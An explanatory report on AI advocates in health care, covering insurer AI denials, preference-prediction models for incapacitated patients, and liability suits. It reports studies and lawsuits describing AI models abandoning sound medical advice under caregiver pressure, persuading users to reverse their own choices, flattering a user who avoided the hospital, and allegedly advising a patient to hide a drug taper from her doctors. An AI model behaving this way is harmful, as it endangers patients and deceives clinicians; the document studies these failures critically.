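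The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) contends that UnitedHealth members overpaid for their insurance because an algorithm did work that the company had promised people would do. On September 1, a magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add a defense under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved, according to the *Scheduling Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026) denied all liability.

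No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made the denials. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask to represent all affected members, with the case expected to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates have probably been pushed back, because in September the judge extended a related deadline and told both sides to propose new dates for others. A win for the plaintiffs might not establish how accurate the algorithm was, since their contract claims are about who made the decisions.

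### Rules on AI in claims review

The rules that apply to a denial depend on who regulates the plan.

| Plan | Main rule that bears on AI |
|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | An algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances can't decide medical necessity, and a health professional must review such denials |
| Medicaid managed care | "An individual" with appropriate expertise must make the decision to deny care |
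| Private employer plans | Every claim must get a "full and fair" review, but no guidance explains what this means for AI |
| Plans under state insurance law | In some states, only a clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary, or the insurer must disclose its use of AI |

According to KFF, Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to deny care on medical grounds, Utah requires insurers to disclose that they use AI to review care, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect the AI systems. But these state laws generally don't apply to health plans in which the employer pays claims itself, and those plans cover most workers who get insurance through an employer. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome, but to leave states some power to protect consumers.

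Requiring a human to make the final decision may not change much if the human approves whatever the software suggests. Cigna is defending a lawsuit over a system called PxDx, which allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one claim a second. An AI advocate can check for this in the claim file by looking at who reviewed the request, what that person's specialty was, and whether the notes mention anything specific to the patient. If Dana's file showed that nobody had opened her headache diary, she could argue on appeal that she never got a full and fair review. That argument might win her a new review, but she would still need to show that she meets the two-drug rule.

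### The insurers' case for review

Some treatments that doctors order don't help, and all the members of a plan share the cost. If a hypothetical plan with 10,000 members pays for an $8,000 drug for 100 people who would do as well on a cheap one, that costs $800,000, or $80 per member. A patient and her doctor have little reason to consider this cost, because the other members pay almost all of it.

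One of the better examples is traditional Medicare's test of prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides. The program saved about $650 million over four years, and Medicare extended it nationwide after finding that it met the test's conditions, which included maintaining access and quality of care. However, the need for an ambulance is easier to judge than the need for a migraine drug, because it is easier to predict whether a patient can travel by car than how well she will respond to a drug.

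Insurers can also be sued for approving too much. Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers are suing UnitedHealth for allegedly approving improper claims in plans that the employers fund (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). In such plans, the employer pays for claims that the insurer carelessly approves. The employers also allege undisclosed fees.

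This is a good argument for some review, but it doesn't justify every rule. Savings figures usually leave out the cost of delays and doctors' time. Dana's two-drug rule makes sense if many people do well on the cheaper drugs, but much less sense for someone who has already tried them. Her advocate doesn't have to weigh her treatment against other people's premiums. That is the insurer's job, though the insurer can do it fairly only if the advocate tells it the truth.

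### Does AI on both sides only raise costs?

Insurers use AI to review claims, and patients now use it to contest denials. In a November 2025 PBS News interview by Rogin, Mufson and Immell, the law professor Jennifer Oliva called this an "AI arms race" and predicted that insurers would respond to better appeals by improving their own systems. Shachar worries about a treadmill that "just speeds up." If they are right, both sides could keep spending more on software while patients get the same treatment as before.

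For AI to do nothing but raise costs, appeals would have to increase without improving decisions. Appeals showed little sign of surging through 2024. People appealed 11.7 percent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2023 and 11.5 percent in 2024, and less than 1 percent of ACA marketplace denials in both years. External appeals in the marketplace rose from about 5,000 to 5,881, while the share of internal appeals that insurers rejected rose from 56 to 66 percent, judging by KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* and its report for the following year. Insurers' tougher response to AI-written letters could explain the rise in rejections, but so could weaker appeals or a different mix of insurers.

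These figures mostly predate the spread of appeal tools. For 2025, insurers had to publish the percentage of denials they reversed but not the number of appeals they received, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether AI has increased that number.

AI can also make disputes cheaper. If software at the doctor's office detects a missing test result before the request goes out, nobody has to write or read an appeal. It took three people or companies to find Evins's coding error, and better software might have caught it on the first day. Insurers benefit too, since they pay staff to handle appeals.

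More appeals could also discourage bad denials. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $10,000 treatment. If *a* is the chance that the patient appeals and *s* is the chance that she wins, the insurer's expected saving, before the cost of handling the appeal, is:

$10,000 × (1 − *as*)

At the 2024 Medicare Advantage rates, the insurer's average saving is about $9,070. If half of patients appealed and won at the same rate, it would fall to about $5,970. The insurer would still save money, but it would have more reason to get its first decision right. Oliva fears that insurers will instead use AI to identify patients who are unlikely to appeal, or to live long enough to finish an appeal, and deny their claims. She offers no evidence that any insurer does this. If one did, wider access to AI advocates would help only if those patients used them, and they may be too ill to do so.

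### When every patient has an agent

Separate advocates could also interfere with one another when their patients need the same limited resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in four simulated settings, including a fully booked clinic. Urgent patients called during the morning, and fitting one in meant moving someone else's routine appointment. An attempt succeeded if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. One version used a single AI agent for all callers, while another gave each caller a separate agent that could message the others.

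A single agent usually did better than separate agents, especially when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In that case, separate agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 57 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for a single agent. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 70 and 85 percent. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol shrank to 4 percentage points. For most models, separate agents that couldn't message one another did at least as well as those that could.

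Claude agents running on Opus 5 often failed by booking an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine visit, while those running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 tended to suggest a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. The failures didn't come from agents fighting over appointments. In most of the cases that Opus 5 missed, at least one agent had all the facts it needed. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, Opus 5's success rate across all the scenarios rose from 71 to 95 percent. The single agent's rate was 84 percent, but it didn't get the same instructions.

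The simulation included no insurers or appeals, and it applies to them only loosely. An insurer doesn't have a fixed number of approvals to give out, so a win for Dana wouldn't take the injections away from a particular patient, even if it slightly raised everyone's premiums. The single agent also has no obvious counterpart here. An agent that served every member of a plan would have to balance their interests, which is roughly what the insurer says it already does, and Dana would still need someone to argue for her.

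An appeal may depend on a statement from a doctor who has little time to write one. A neurologist, for example, might have one free hour a week to write statements for insurers. If 20 patients' chatbots each ask him for one by Friday and call the request urgent, he can't tell which appeals are actually due first. An agent working for his practice could sort the requests by deadline, but only if the patients' chatbots reported their deadlines honestly.

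## Relaying preferences and speaking for a patient who cannot

Dana can correct her chatbot if it misstates what she wants, but her father, Martin, may not be able to correct his. Suppose Martin is 82, has heart failure, and has used an AI advocate for two years to manage his appointments and write to his doctors. In March he spent two weeks on a ventilator, and afterwards he typed, "I'm never going through that again." In November, pneumonia leaves him too confused to make decisions. His doctors need to know whether to put him back on a ventilator if his breathing fails.

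### Repeating, interpreting and predicting

Martin's AI could repeat his message and give its date. It could interpret the message, perhaps concluding that he objected to the length of his stay and would accept a ventilator for a few days. Or it could predict his wishes about something he never discussed, such as a feeding tube.

If the AI tells the hospital that "Martin would refuse a ventilator," it should make clear whether it is quoting him, interpreting his words or guessing. Anyone can check a quotation against the original. Dana and the doctors may disagree about an interpretation, but they can read the words it is based on. A guess may depend on patterns that nobody can inspect, and Martin cannot say if it is wrong.

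Relaying a patient's wishes can be hard because hospitals often have no accurate record of them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in which patients' stated preferences for end-of-life care matched the orders in their records only 30.2 percent of the time. Relatives can also fail to relay a patient's wishes. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) quotes a man whose mother had wanted a quiet death. In the panic of her final hours, he told the doctor something else.

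### Substituted judgment and best interests

A surrogate deciding for a patient is usually supposed to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the question of what the patient would choose in his present circumstances, if he were able to, from the moral claim that other people should do what he would have chosen. An AI might help predict his choice, but the accuracy of its prediction couldn't establish that others should follow it. Some ethicists think the family's well-being should count as well.

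When nobody knows what the patient would want, the surrogate uses the best-interests standard and chooses what is best for the patient's welfare. English law applies this standard to all decisions made on a patient's behalf, though decision-makers must consider the patient's past wishes. A surrogate using substituted judgment for Martin would ask whether he would rather risk death than go back on a ventilator, while one using best interests would ask whether a ventilator would do him more good than harm.

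Surrogates often guess wrong about what a patient would want. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed studies in which patients and their surrogates separately answered the same questions about hypothetical illnesses. The surrogates gave the patient's answer 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) says that even close relatives rarely exceed 68 percent, but that figure is an average, so some surrogates did better.

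The 68 percent accuracy is also hard to judge, because a guess that ignores the individual patient can be right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question. If 70 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment, someone who always predicts refusal will be right 70 percent of the time.

### A model trained on one patient

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of a patient preference predictor mainly to a 2014 proposal by the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler. They wanted to survey many people about hypothetical treatments and use traits such as age and religion to estimate what a particular patient would choose. Critics objected that this treats a patient as a member of a group rather than as a person with his own reasons.

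In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a predictor personalized to the individual patient. They describe a 26-year-old woman who has been in a persistent vegetative state for months. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her by tube. The predictor would be a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on text by or about her.

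That text could include emails, social media posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. While they are well, people could also answer questions about hypothetical treatments or play games that make them choose between, say, a longer life and less pain. Relatives could add what they know. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain she would be. Ideally she would have agreed to all this in advance and chosen which data to include. Relatives with the legal authority to decide for her would also decide how much weight to give the prediction.

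One objection is that even if a model correctly predicts that Martin would refuse a ventilator, he hasn't refused it. Some critics add that software can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't demand this of relatives, who may know what a patient wants without knowing why. That answers the point about reasons, but if Martin appointed Dana, heChose her to speak for him, and he made no such choice about the software. He could also choose a predictor in advance, though he might have little idea what it would predict.

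Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, welcome the suggestion that the model could draft a patient's advance directive, his written instructions for future care, while he can still correct it. This would come closer to a real choice by the patient.

A patient's past words may also not fit new circumstances. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. People also present themselves selectively online. Earp and colleagues point out that advance directives and relatives' memories go out of date too, while a model could include messages from the past few weeks. But a recent message, such as Martin's email last week about his garden, may not help determine whether he would want a ventilator.

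A third worry is that families would lose their role. Earp and colleagues want the predictor to supplement relatives, not replace them, and think it could relieve some of the stress of deciding alone. They also cite research in which only 21.8 percent of patients still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Even as a supplement, though, the predictor could strongly influence a dispute. If the young woman's husband and parents disagreed, whichever side its prediction matched would probably have the advantage.

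Marchegiani (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. People can read a patient's messages themselves if the messages show what she wanted, and if they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training and still sound like her. Fine-tuning also discards context, such as whether she was joking and whom she was talking to. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find the relevant statements and present them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would decide what the statements meant.

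Marchegiani's dilemma may be too simple, because many small hints could together support a prediction even if no single message settles the question. Her tool would also involve some interpretation in selecting relevant messages and sorting them by the side they support. Still, the tool suits an AI advocate better than a predictor does, because Dana could read Martin's words and dispute how they were sorted.

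### Tests of prediction

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to test three statistical models that predict whether a person would want CPR. One model used only demographic data, another used information that a medical record would probably contain, and the third added more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's own partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6 percent.

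Language models have had mixed results at predicting patients' choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, correctly predicted which treatment patients would choose about 70 percent of the time after seeing a sample of their other answers. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53 percent with five sample answers to 64 percent with ten, then leveled off.

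*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict individuals' decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. Showing the models a person's earlier decisions produced little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network trained on the same examples reached 82 percent accuracy when people had to pick one of the patients, so the examples contained useful information. These decisions were about strangers, however, and people may reason differently about their own care.

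None of these studies tested a model fine-tuned on years of a patient's messages, and Earp and colleagues said in April 2026 that they hadn't finished a prototype. An accuracy of about 70 percent is close to what human surrogates achieve, so it is a weak reason to overrule a daughter. A model could be more useful for a patient who has no one to speak for them. But *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalized patients, so a model might be least accurate for people who already have the least say.

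### Can software be a health care proxy?

No law appears to let software act as a health care proxy, the person a patient appoints to make medical decisions if the patient no longer can. New York requires the proxy to be an adult, and California requires an individual. In England, anyone who holds a lasting power of attorney for health decisions must be at least 18. These laws don't stop a human proxy from consulting an AI, but the human has to make the decision.

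A proxy's power varies between countries. In Singapore, according to Sim and colleagues, doctors must consider the patient's best interests and don't have to follow even a legally appointed human proxy's instructions about resuscitation. Giving software the legal status of a proxy there would require new law, and doctors still might not have to follow its instructions.

### Fifteen people train an AI to speak for them

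In four workshops in Singapore, Sim and colleagues had 15 adults aged 41 to 68 train a chatbot called ACPAgent to say whether they would want CPR. Most had seen a close relative or friend through a life-limiting illness. Six couldn't name anyone they would trust as their proxy.

The participants told ACPAgent which activities and goals mattered to them and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, starting with a treatable infection and ending with a patient who had weeks to live and whose relatives disagreed about CPR. Each time, they made their own choice before seeing ACPAgent's recommendation and reasoning, and then gave it feedback. ACPAgent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the system only simulated training by adding each person's latest answers to the next prompt.

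Participants said they agreed with ACPAgent in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7 percent). In nine of those 65, it had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they changed their minds. It matched their original choices in only 56 decisions (75 percent). A rule chosen in hindsight that ignored the participants and recommended CPR in the first two scenarios but not in the last three would have matched 53 of their original choices.

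The nine reversals could be a benefit if ACPAgent raised considerations that people had overlooked, but they could also mean that its fluent explanations led people to abandon their own preferences. A proxy that persuades the person it represents to agree with it will seem more accurate than it is. One man, by contrast, complained that ACPAgent was "very agreeable" and should have challenged him more.

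Participants disagreed about how much power a system like ACPAgent should have. Some wanted it only to help them work out their values or start a conversation with their parents. One woman would rather have ACPAgent decide than a doctor, and thought it might be better than relatives who wanted her to live no matter what. A man who had agreed with ACPAgent in four of the five scenarios said a decision about life support was too painful for a bot to make. Others would accept it as a proxy only if a human witnessed the process or approved the result.

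Sim and colleagues think the most feasible role for AI over the next five to ten years is as an advocate, which they place between a tool and a proxy. It would speak up for wishes the patient had expressed but wouldn't replace human oversight. They leave open whether it should only repeat those wishes or also argue for them and adapt as the patient changes. Adapting is riskier because it requires the AI to interpret and predict.

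One mother chose CPR in most scenarios, even though she knew it often fails, because she wanted her children to know that somebody had tried. An AI that had read only her doubts about CPR might have wrongly told the doctors that she would refuse it.

### When the user is a caregiver

Many patients who need someone to speak for them have a relative who uses the AI on their behalf. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested how AI models respond when the person speaking for the patient wants the wrong care. Their benchmark, CareDistance, has 450 cases, 150 each about older adults, children and animals. The user is the patient's adult child, parent or owner, and the model plays a doctor or a vet.

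In each case, professional guidance supports one option over another. A simulated caregiver either asks a neutral question or says they prefer the inferior option, and the conversation continues for up to five turns. The medical facts stay the same. Another AI model judges when the advice first becomes inappropriate. The table includes only cases where a model's first answer to the neutral question was appropriate, so each failure is a switch away from advice the model was able to give.

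| Model | Switched after neutral follow-up | Switched when the caregiver preferred worse care | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% | 51.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% | 10.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% | 34.1 |

Kimi K2.5 had the smallest increase, partly because it often failed even without pressure. A seventh model, Muse Spark 1.3, was more resistant, with increases of 6.2 points in the cases about older adults and 11.3 in those about children. Mishra and colleagues didn't test it on cases about animals.

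Most models resisted at first but gave in when the caregiver persisted. Claude Sonnet 5 had given in in 7.1 percent of cases after its first reply, 42.0 percent after its second and 70.2 percent after its fifth. In one conversation, the parent of a healthy baby who often spat up asked for a drug to reduce stomach acid. Claude explained that the drug wouldn't help and could raise the risk of infection. The parent said medicine was the only option they could manage and asked about a short trial. Claude repeated its objections but offered to write the prescription.

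A caregiver's manner mattered less than what they asked for. Expressing distress or claiming to know the patient best, for example, raised switching by an average of only 2.0 to 6.9 points if the caregiver didn't also request worse care. When the caregiver did request worse care, saying that nothing else was practical was the most effective of the five approaches tested. Such constraints can be real, and a good adviser would look for another option the caregiver could manage.

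The exact figures are uncertain. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations about older adults and children. By their ratings, the preference for worse care raised switching by 20.0 and 16.7 points, compared with 46.7 by the AI judge's. They mostly agreed with the AI about conversations with a stated preference but found more failures in the neutral ones. The sample exaggerated the difference between their estimates and the AI's, because Mishra and colleagues had selected neutral conversations in which the AI judge found no failures. All the conversations were simulated, so we can't tell from them how often real caregivers get bad advice.

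Mishra and colleagues then took 112 cases in which an older patient could plausibly have asked for advice himself, and compared the same request from the patient and from his adult child. Across the six models in the table, the preference for worse care raised switching by an average of 35.4 points when the patient stated it and 33.4 when the child did. This difference could easily be due to chance.

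The models also rarely asked what the patient wanted. When a caregiver preferred worse care, the models asked about the patient's wishes, or recommended checking them, in 12.6 percent of the replies where their advice first became inappropriate. They did so in 17.5 percent of final replies in conversations where the advice stayed appropriate.

These models were playing clinicians, and a clinician shouldn't recommend inferior care just because someone asks for it. An advocate can defer more readily to a patient who can still decide for himself, but it shouldn't give a relative's preference the same weight, because the relative wouldn't undergo the treatment. For an advocate, the similar results for patients and caregivers are therefore more worrying than the fact that the models changed their recommendations.

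Nobody told the models in this test that they were the patient's advocate, and telling them might help. In the pediatric cases, Mishra and colleagues tried adding an instruction to put the patient's care first, offer alternatives and explain why a request was inappropriate. When caregivers combined a preference for worse care with one of the five approaches, the instruction cut Claude Sonnet 5's switching from 56.7 to 42.1 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40.1 to 32.4 percent. A company offering an AI advocate would need to do more than add a similar instruction to its prompt.

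### A daughter's instruction

Suppose Martin appointed Dana his health care proxy and gave her access to his AI advocate. She tells it, "Write to the hospital and insist that they put him on the ventilator." She has never seen the message he typed in March. The AI has that message and another from August, in which he said he hoped to be at his granddaughter's graduation next June.

Martin is still the AI's principal. Dana has the legal authority to decide for him, but she is supposed to decide as he would. Before writing anything, the AI should ask whether anyone has talked to him about it today. He is confused but conscious, and he may be able to say something about what he wants even if he can't make the decision.

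The AI should also show Dana both messages in full, with their dates. It shouldn't summarize them as a refusal, because "that" in the March message could mean the ventilator itself or the two weeks he spent on it. Dana may know which, perhaps because he told her he could put up with a few days. She may also simply be frightened of losing him. Martin might want her feelings to count, like the mother who chose CPR for her children's sake, but Dana would need some reason to think so.

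If Dana still wants the ventilator, the AI can help her write a letter requesting it. The letter should say that she is making the request as his proxy, quote both messages, and explain why she reads them as she does. It can't say that he asked for the ventilator. If she wants to leave out the March message, the AI should decline to write the letter and tell her why, but she can still call the doctors herself.

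It is harder to say whether the AI should send the doctors the March message against Dana's wishes. The case for sending it is that Martin's doctors may be about to do something he said he never wanted again, and he can't remind them. But he never gave the AI permission to share the message, and a remark he typed after a miserable two weeks is weak grounds for going against the person he chose to speak for him. The AI shouldn't send it unless Martin asked it to. If he had written "make sure the doctors know this," he would have given the AI a message to deliver, and Dana's authority to make his medical decisions wouldn't obviously include the right to suppress it.

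The AI could have settled this in March by asking Martin whether he wanted Dana and his doctors to see what he had written. It could also have asked what he meant and helped him put the answer in an advance directive.

If his breathing fails before anyone resolves the question, the doctors will probably start the ventilator, since they can stop it later but can't reverse his death. The AI shouldn't try to delay them. Dana and the doctors could still limit how long he stays on it by agreeing to try it for a few days and stop if he isn't improving. That might give him a chance of reaching the graduation without another two weeks like those in March.

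## Who is liable when advocacy does harm

A patient harmed by an AI advocate has to sue a company or a person. In a negligence claim, she must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of it, and caused her loss by doing so. Malpractice is negligence by a professional. Courts measure a doctor against the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the same circumstances. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, sometimes even if the manufacturer was careful. Misrepresentation covers false statements that harmed someone who relied on them.

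Whichever theory she uses, she usually has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not made the difference.

| What went wrong | Likely defendant | Main theories | Hardest thing to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient drops or avoids good treatment on the AI's word | The AI's provider | Product liability, negligence | That with better advice she would have acted differently and escaped the injury |
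| The AI misses an appeal deadline or misstates a fact | The AI's provider | Breach of contract, misrepresentation | That the appeal would have succeeded |
| A clinician gives way to a harmful request | The clinician, perhaps also the provider | Malpractice, product liability | Against the provider, that the request changed the clinician's decision |
| A clinician ignores a correct warning | The clinician or clinic | Malpractice | That acting on the warning would have changed the outcome |

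If an AI advocate shares a patient's records without permission, the company that provides it could face a privacy claim. If Congress created a duty of loyalty, the company could also face a claim for breaching that duty.

### When a patient follows bad advice

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over advice he got from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. His allegations appear in Tech Justice Law's July 21 complaint, *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026).

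In June 2025, Winters became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to stop. Emergency workers examined him and told him he seemed stable. ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in his recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave." He later asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT told him this was probably nothing dangerous. Hours later, on July 13, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him.

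Winters's doctors concluded that the clots had formed because he wasn't moving enough, which supports his claim that the recliner advice injured him. But they also thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If he already had clots when he collapsed in church, ChatGPT's advice to rest can't have caused those, and his better argument would be that ChatGPT kept him away from doctors who could have found the clots in time.

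To win on that argument, Winters would have to show that he would have gone to a doctor and that the doctor would have caught the problem. OpenAI can point out that emergency workers had just examined him without sending him to the hospital, and that he had resisted other people's advice to go. His lawyers attribute that resistance to ChatGPT. The chat logs will help a jury judge that claim, but they can't show what he would have done without the chatbot.

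A jury could also decide that Winters was partly at fault. Under California law, that would only reduce his damages. But he lives in Florida, and a court that applied Florida's rule would award him nothing if he was more than half to blame.

The parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off her anti-seizure drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that she went from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to none. She died in February 2026. Her parents also allege that ChatGPT advised her to hide the change from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*.

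A patient's decision to follow a taper schedule is easier to trace to a chatbot than a decision to stay home. The parents still have to prove that the taper contributed to her death, because people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even while taking their medication. The alleged advice to hide the taper could matter as much as the schedule, since a doctor who knew about the taper could have intervened.

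### OpenAI's defenses

No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable in either case. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose, sued in May 2026. OpenAI replied that his chats involved an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer public, according to Particle.news' *Family Sues OpenAI Over Teen's Overdose, Seeks to Halt ChatGPT Health*. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. Retiring the model weakens the case for a court order against it, but a company can still owe damages for a product it no longer sells.

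OpenAI gave a fuller answer in an earlier suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. His parents claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In November 2025, OpenAI responded that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, and cited terms of use that he had allegedly broken. It could argue something similar about a patient who relied on ChatGPT in place of a doctor. The patient could reply that a company can't call a use improper if it knows millions of people use its product that way.

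OpenAI could also argue that medical advice isn't a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms that poisoned them. The court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, but suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed that decision.

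This explains why Winters's lawyers write so much about design, alleging that OpenAI built GPT-4o to flatter users and keep them talking. In October 2024, ChatGPT told Winters to consult a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh, but such reminders became rarer as he used it more. A jury could find that giving fewer warnings over time is a design defect without deciding whether a wrong diagnosis is a product.

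Judges are also working out how to manage the growing number of suits. The Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is a February order on a request to coordinate several of the California cases. The order concerns only procedure.

### The Iowa attorney general's suit

State attorneys general can sue without reconstructing a patient's medical history. On October 14, 2026, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to properly warn users about ChatGPT or restrict its use, especially by minors (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Her suit also alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Seven other states filed their own suits the same day.

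Bird is suing OpenAI under Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act, as Carolino notes in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (2026). The act lets her seek a court order without proving that anyone relied on a deception or lost anything because of it. She avoids the causation problems that Winters faces, but she still has to show that OpenAI deceived people about ChatGPT. Even if she won, a patient would still have to prove that ChatGPT's advice caused his injury.

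OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Its spokesperson told Levy the company wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company."

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. Its claims include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, and it wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

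### Practicing medicine without a license

Winters and Wan's parents both accuse OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. In Winters's case, this could make negligence easier to prove. California's evidence code presumes that someone who broke a law was careless if the violation caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect. OpenAI would then have to prove that it took due care.

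Winters's lawyers rely on two laws. The older one bars anyone without a medical license from practicing medicine. The newer one prohibits an AI system from implying that a licensed human is providing its advice. The newer law will be hard for Winters to use because it took effect in January 2026, almost six months after his embolism, as his lawyers acknowledge in the complaint, and because ChatGPT's answers don't usually imply that they come from a person.

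Under the older law, the main question is what counts as practicing medicine. Regulators usually distinguish giving general information from diagnosing or treating a particular person. A chatbot is giving information when it explains what overusing painkillers can do, but if it tells Dana that she has this problem and writes her a schedule for cutting down, it is diagnosing and treating her.

But licensing laws apply whether the advice is good or bad. If ChatGPT was practicing medicine when it misdiagnosed Winters, it was arguably also doing so when it suggested the diagnosis that Patty Costello's allergist confirmed. New York's highest court considered a similar problem in 1926, when a patient sued an unlicensed chiropractor. It held that the missing license wasn't evidence of careless treatment. New York's legislature later changed the rule for people who practice medicine without a license.

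The 1926 rule seems better for AI, because a missing warning or an unreasonable diagnosis is better evidence of what caused an injury than the lack of a license the software could never have obtained. The best argument for the presumption is that an injured patient knows much less than the company about how it tested its model.

Winters also wants a court to make ChatGPT refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, and to pause OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. A complete refusal might have protected him, but it would also stop Dana's chatbot from telling her about the injections, and it would do the most harm to people who use AI because they can't get a doctor.

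### Missed deadlines and false statements

Suppose a patient's chatbot tells her that she has a year to appeal an insurance denial when she has 180 days, and she misses the deadline. Negligence and product liability claims won't help her much, because American courts usually don't allow either for a purely financial loss. She would have a better chance suing the chatbot's provider for breach of contract, misrepresentation or consumer fraud.

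A Canadian case shows how a misrepresentation claim could work. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has also barred companies sued over an AI they developed or used from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

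Moffatt could easily prove his loss, because he knew what the discount was worth. Dana would have to prove that she would have won her appeal. A client whose lawyer misses a deadline faces the same problem, which lawyers call the "case within a case." Judged only by the average for prior authorization appeals in ACA marketplace plans in 2025, Dana would have had a 43 percent chance of winning, so she would probably have lost anyway. A patient with the 80.7 percent average for Medicare Advantage in 2024 could easily show that she would probably have won. But a court would look at Dana's own evidence, and the record of her reaction to propranolol might persuade it.

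If missing treatment also injured her, she could claim for the physical injury, which negligence and product liability do cover. But she would have to prove every step from the missed deadline to the injury, including that she couldn't have gotten the drug another way.

If the chatbot makes Dana's appeal letter false by changing "isn't doing much" to "has failed", and she sends it without noticing, she probably hasn't committed fraud, because she didn't mean to deceive anyone. Federal law lets a health insurer cancel coverage retroactively only for fraud or an intentional misrepresentation. If she notices the change and sends the letter anyway, she loses that protection and can't shift the blame to the software.

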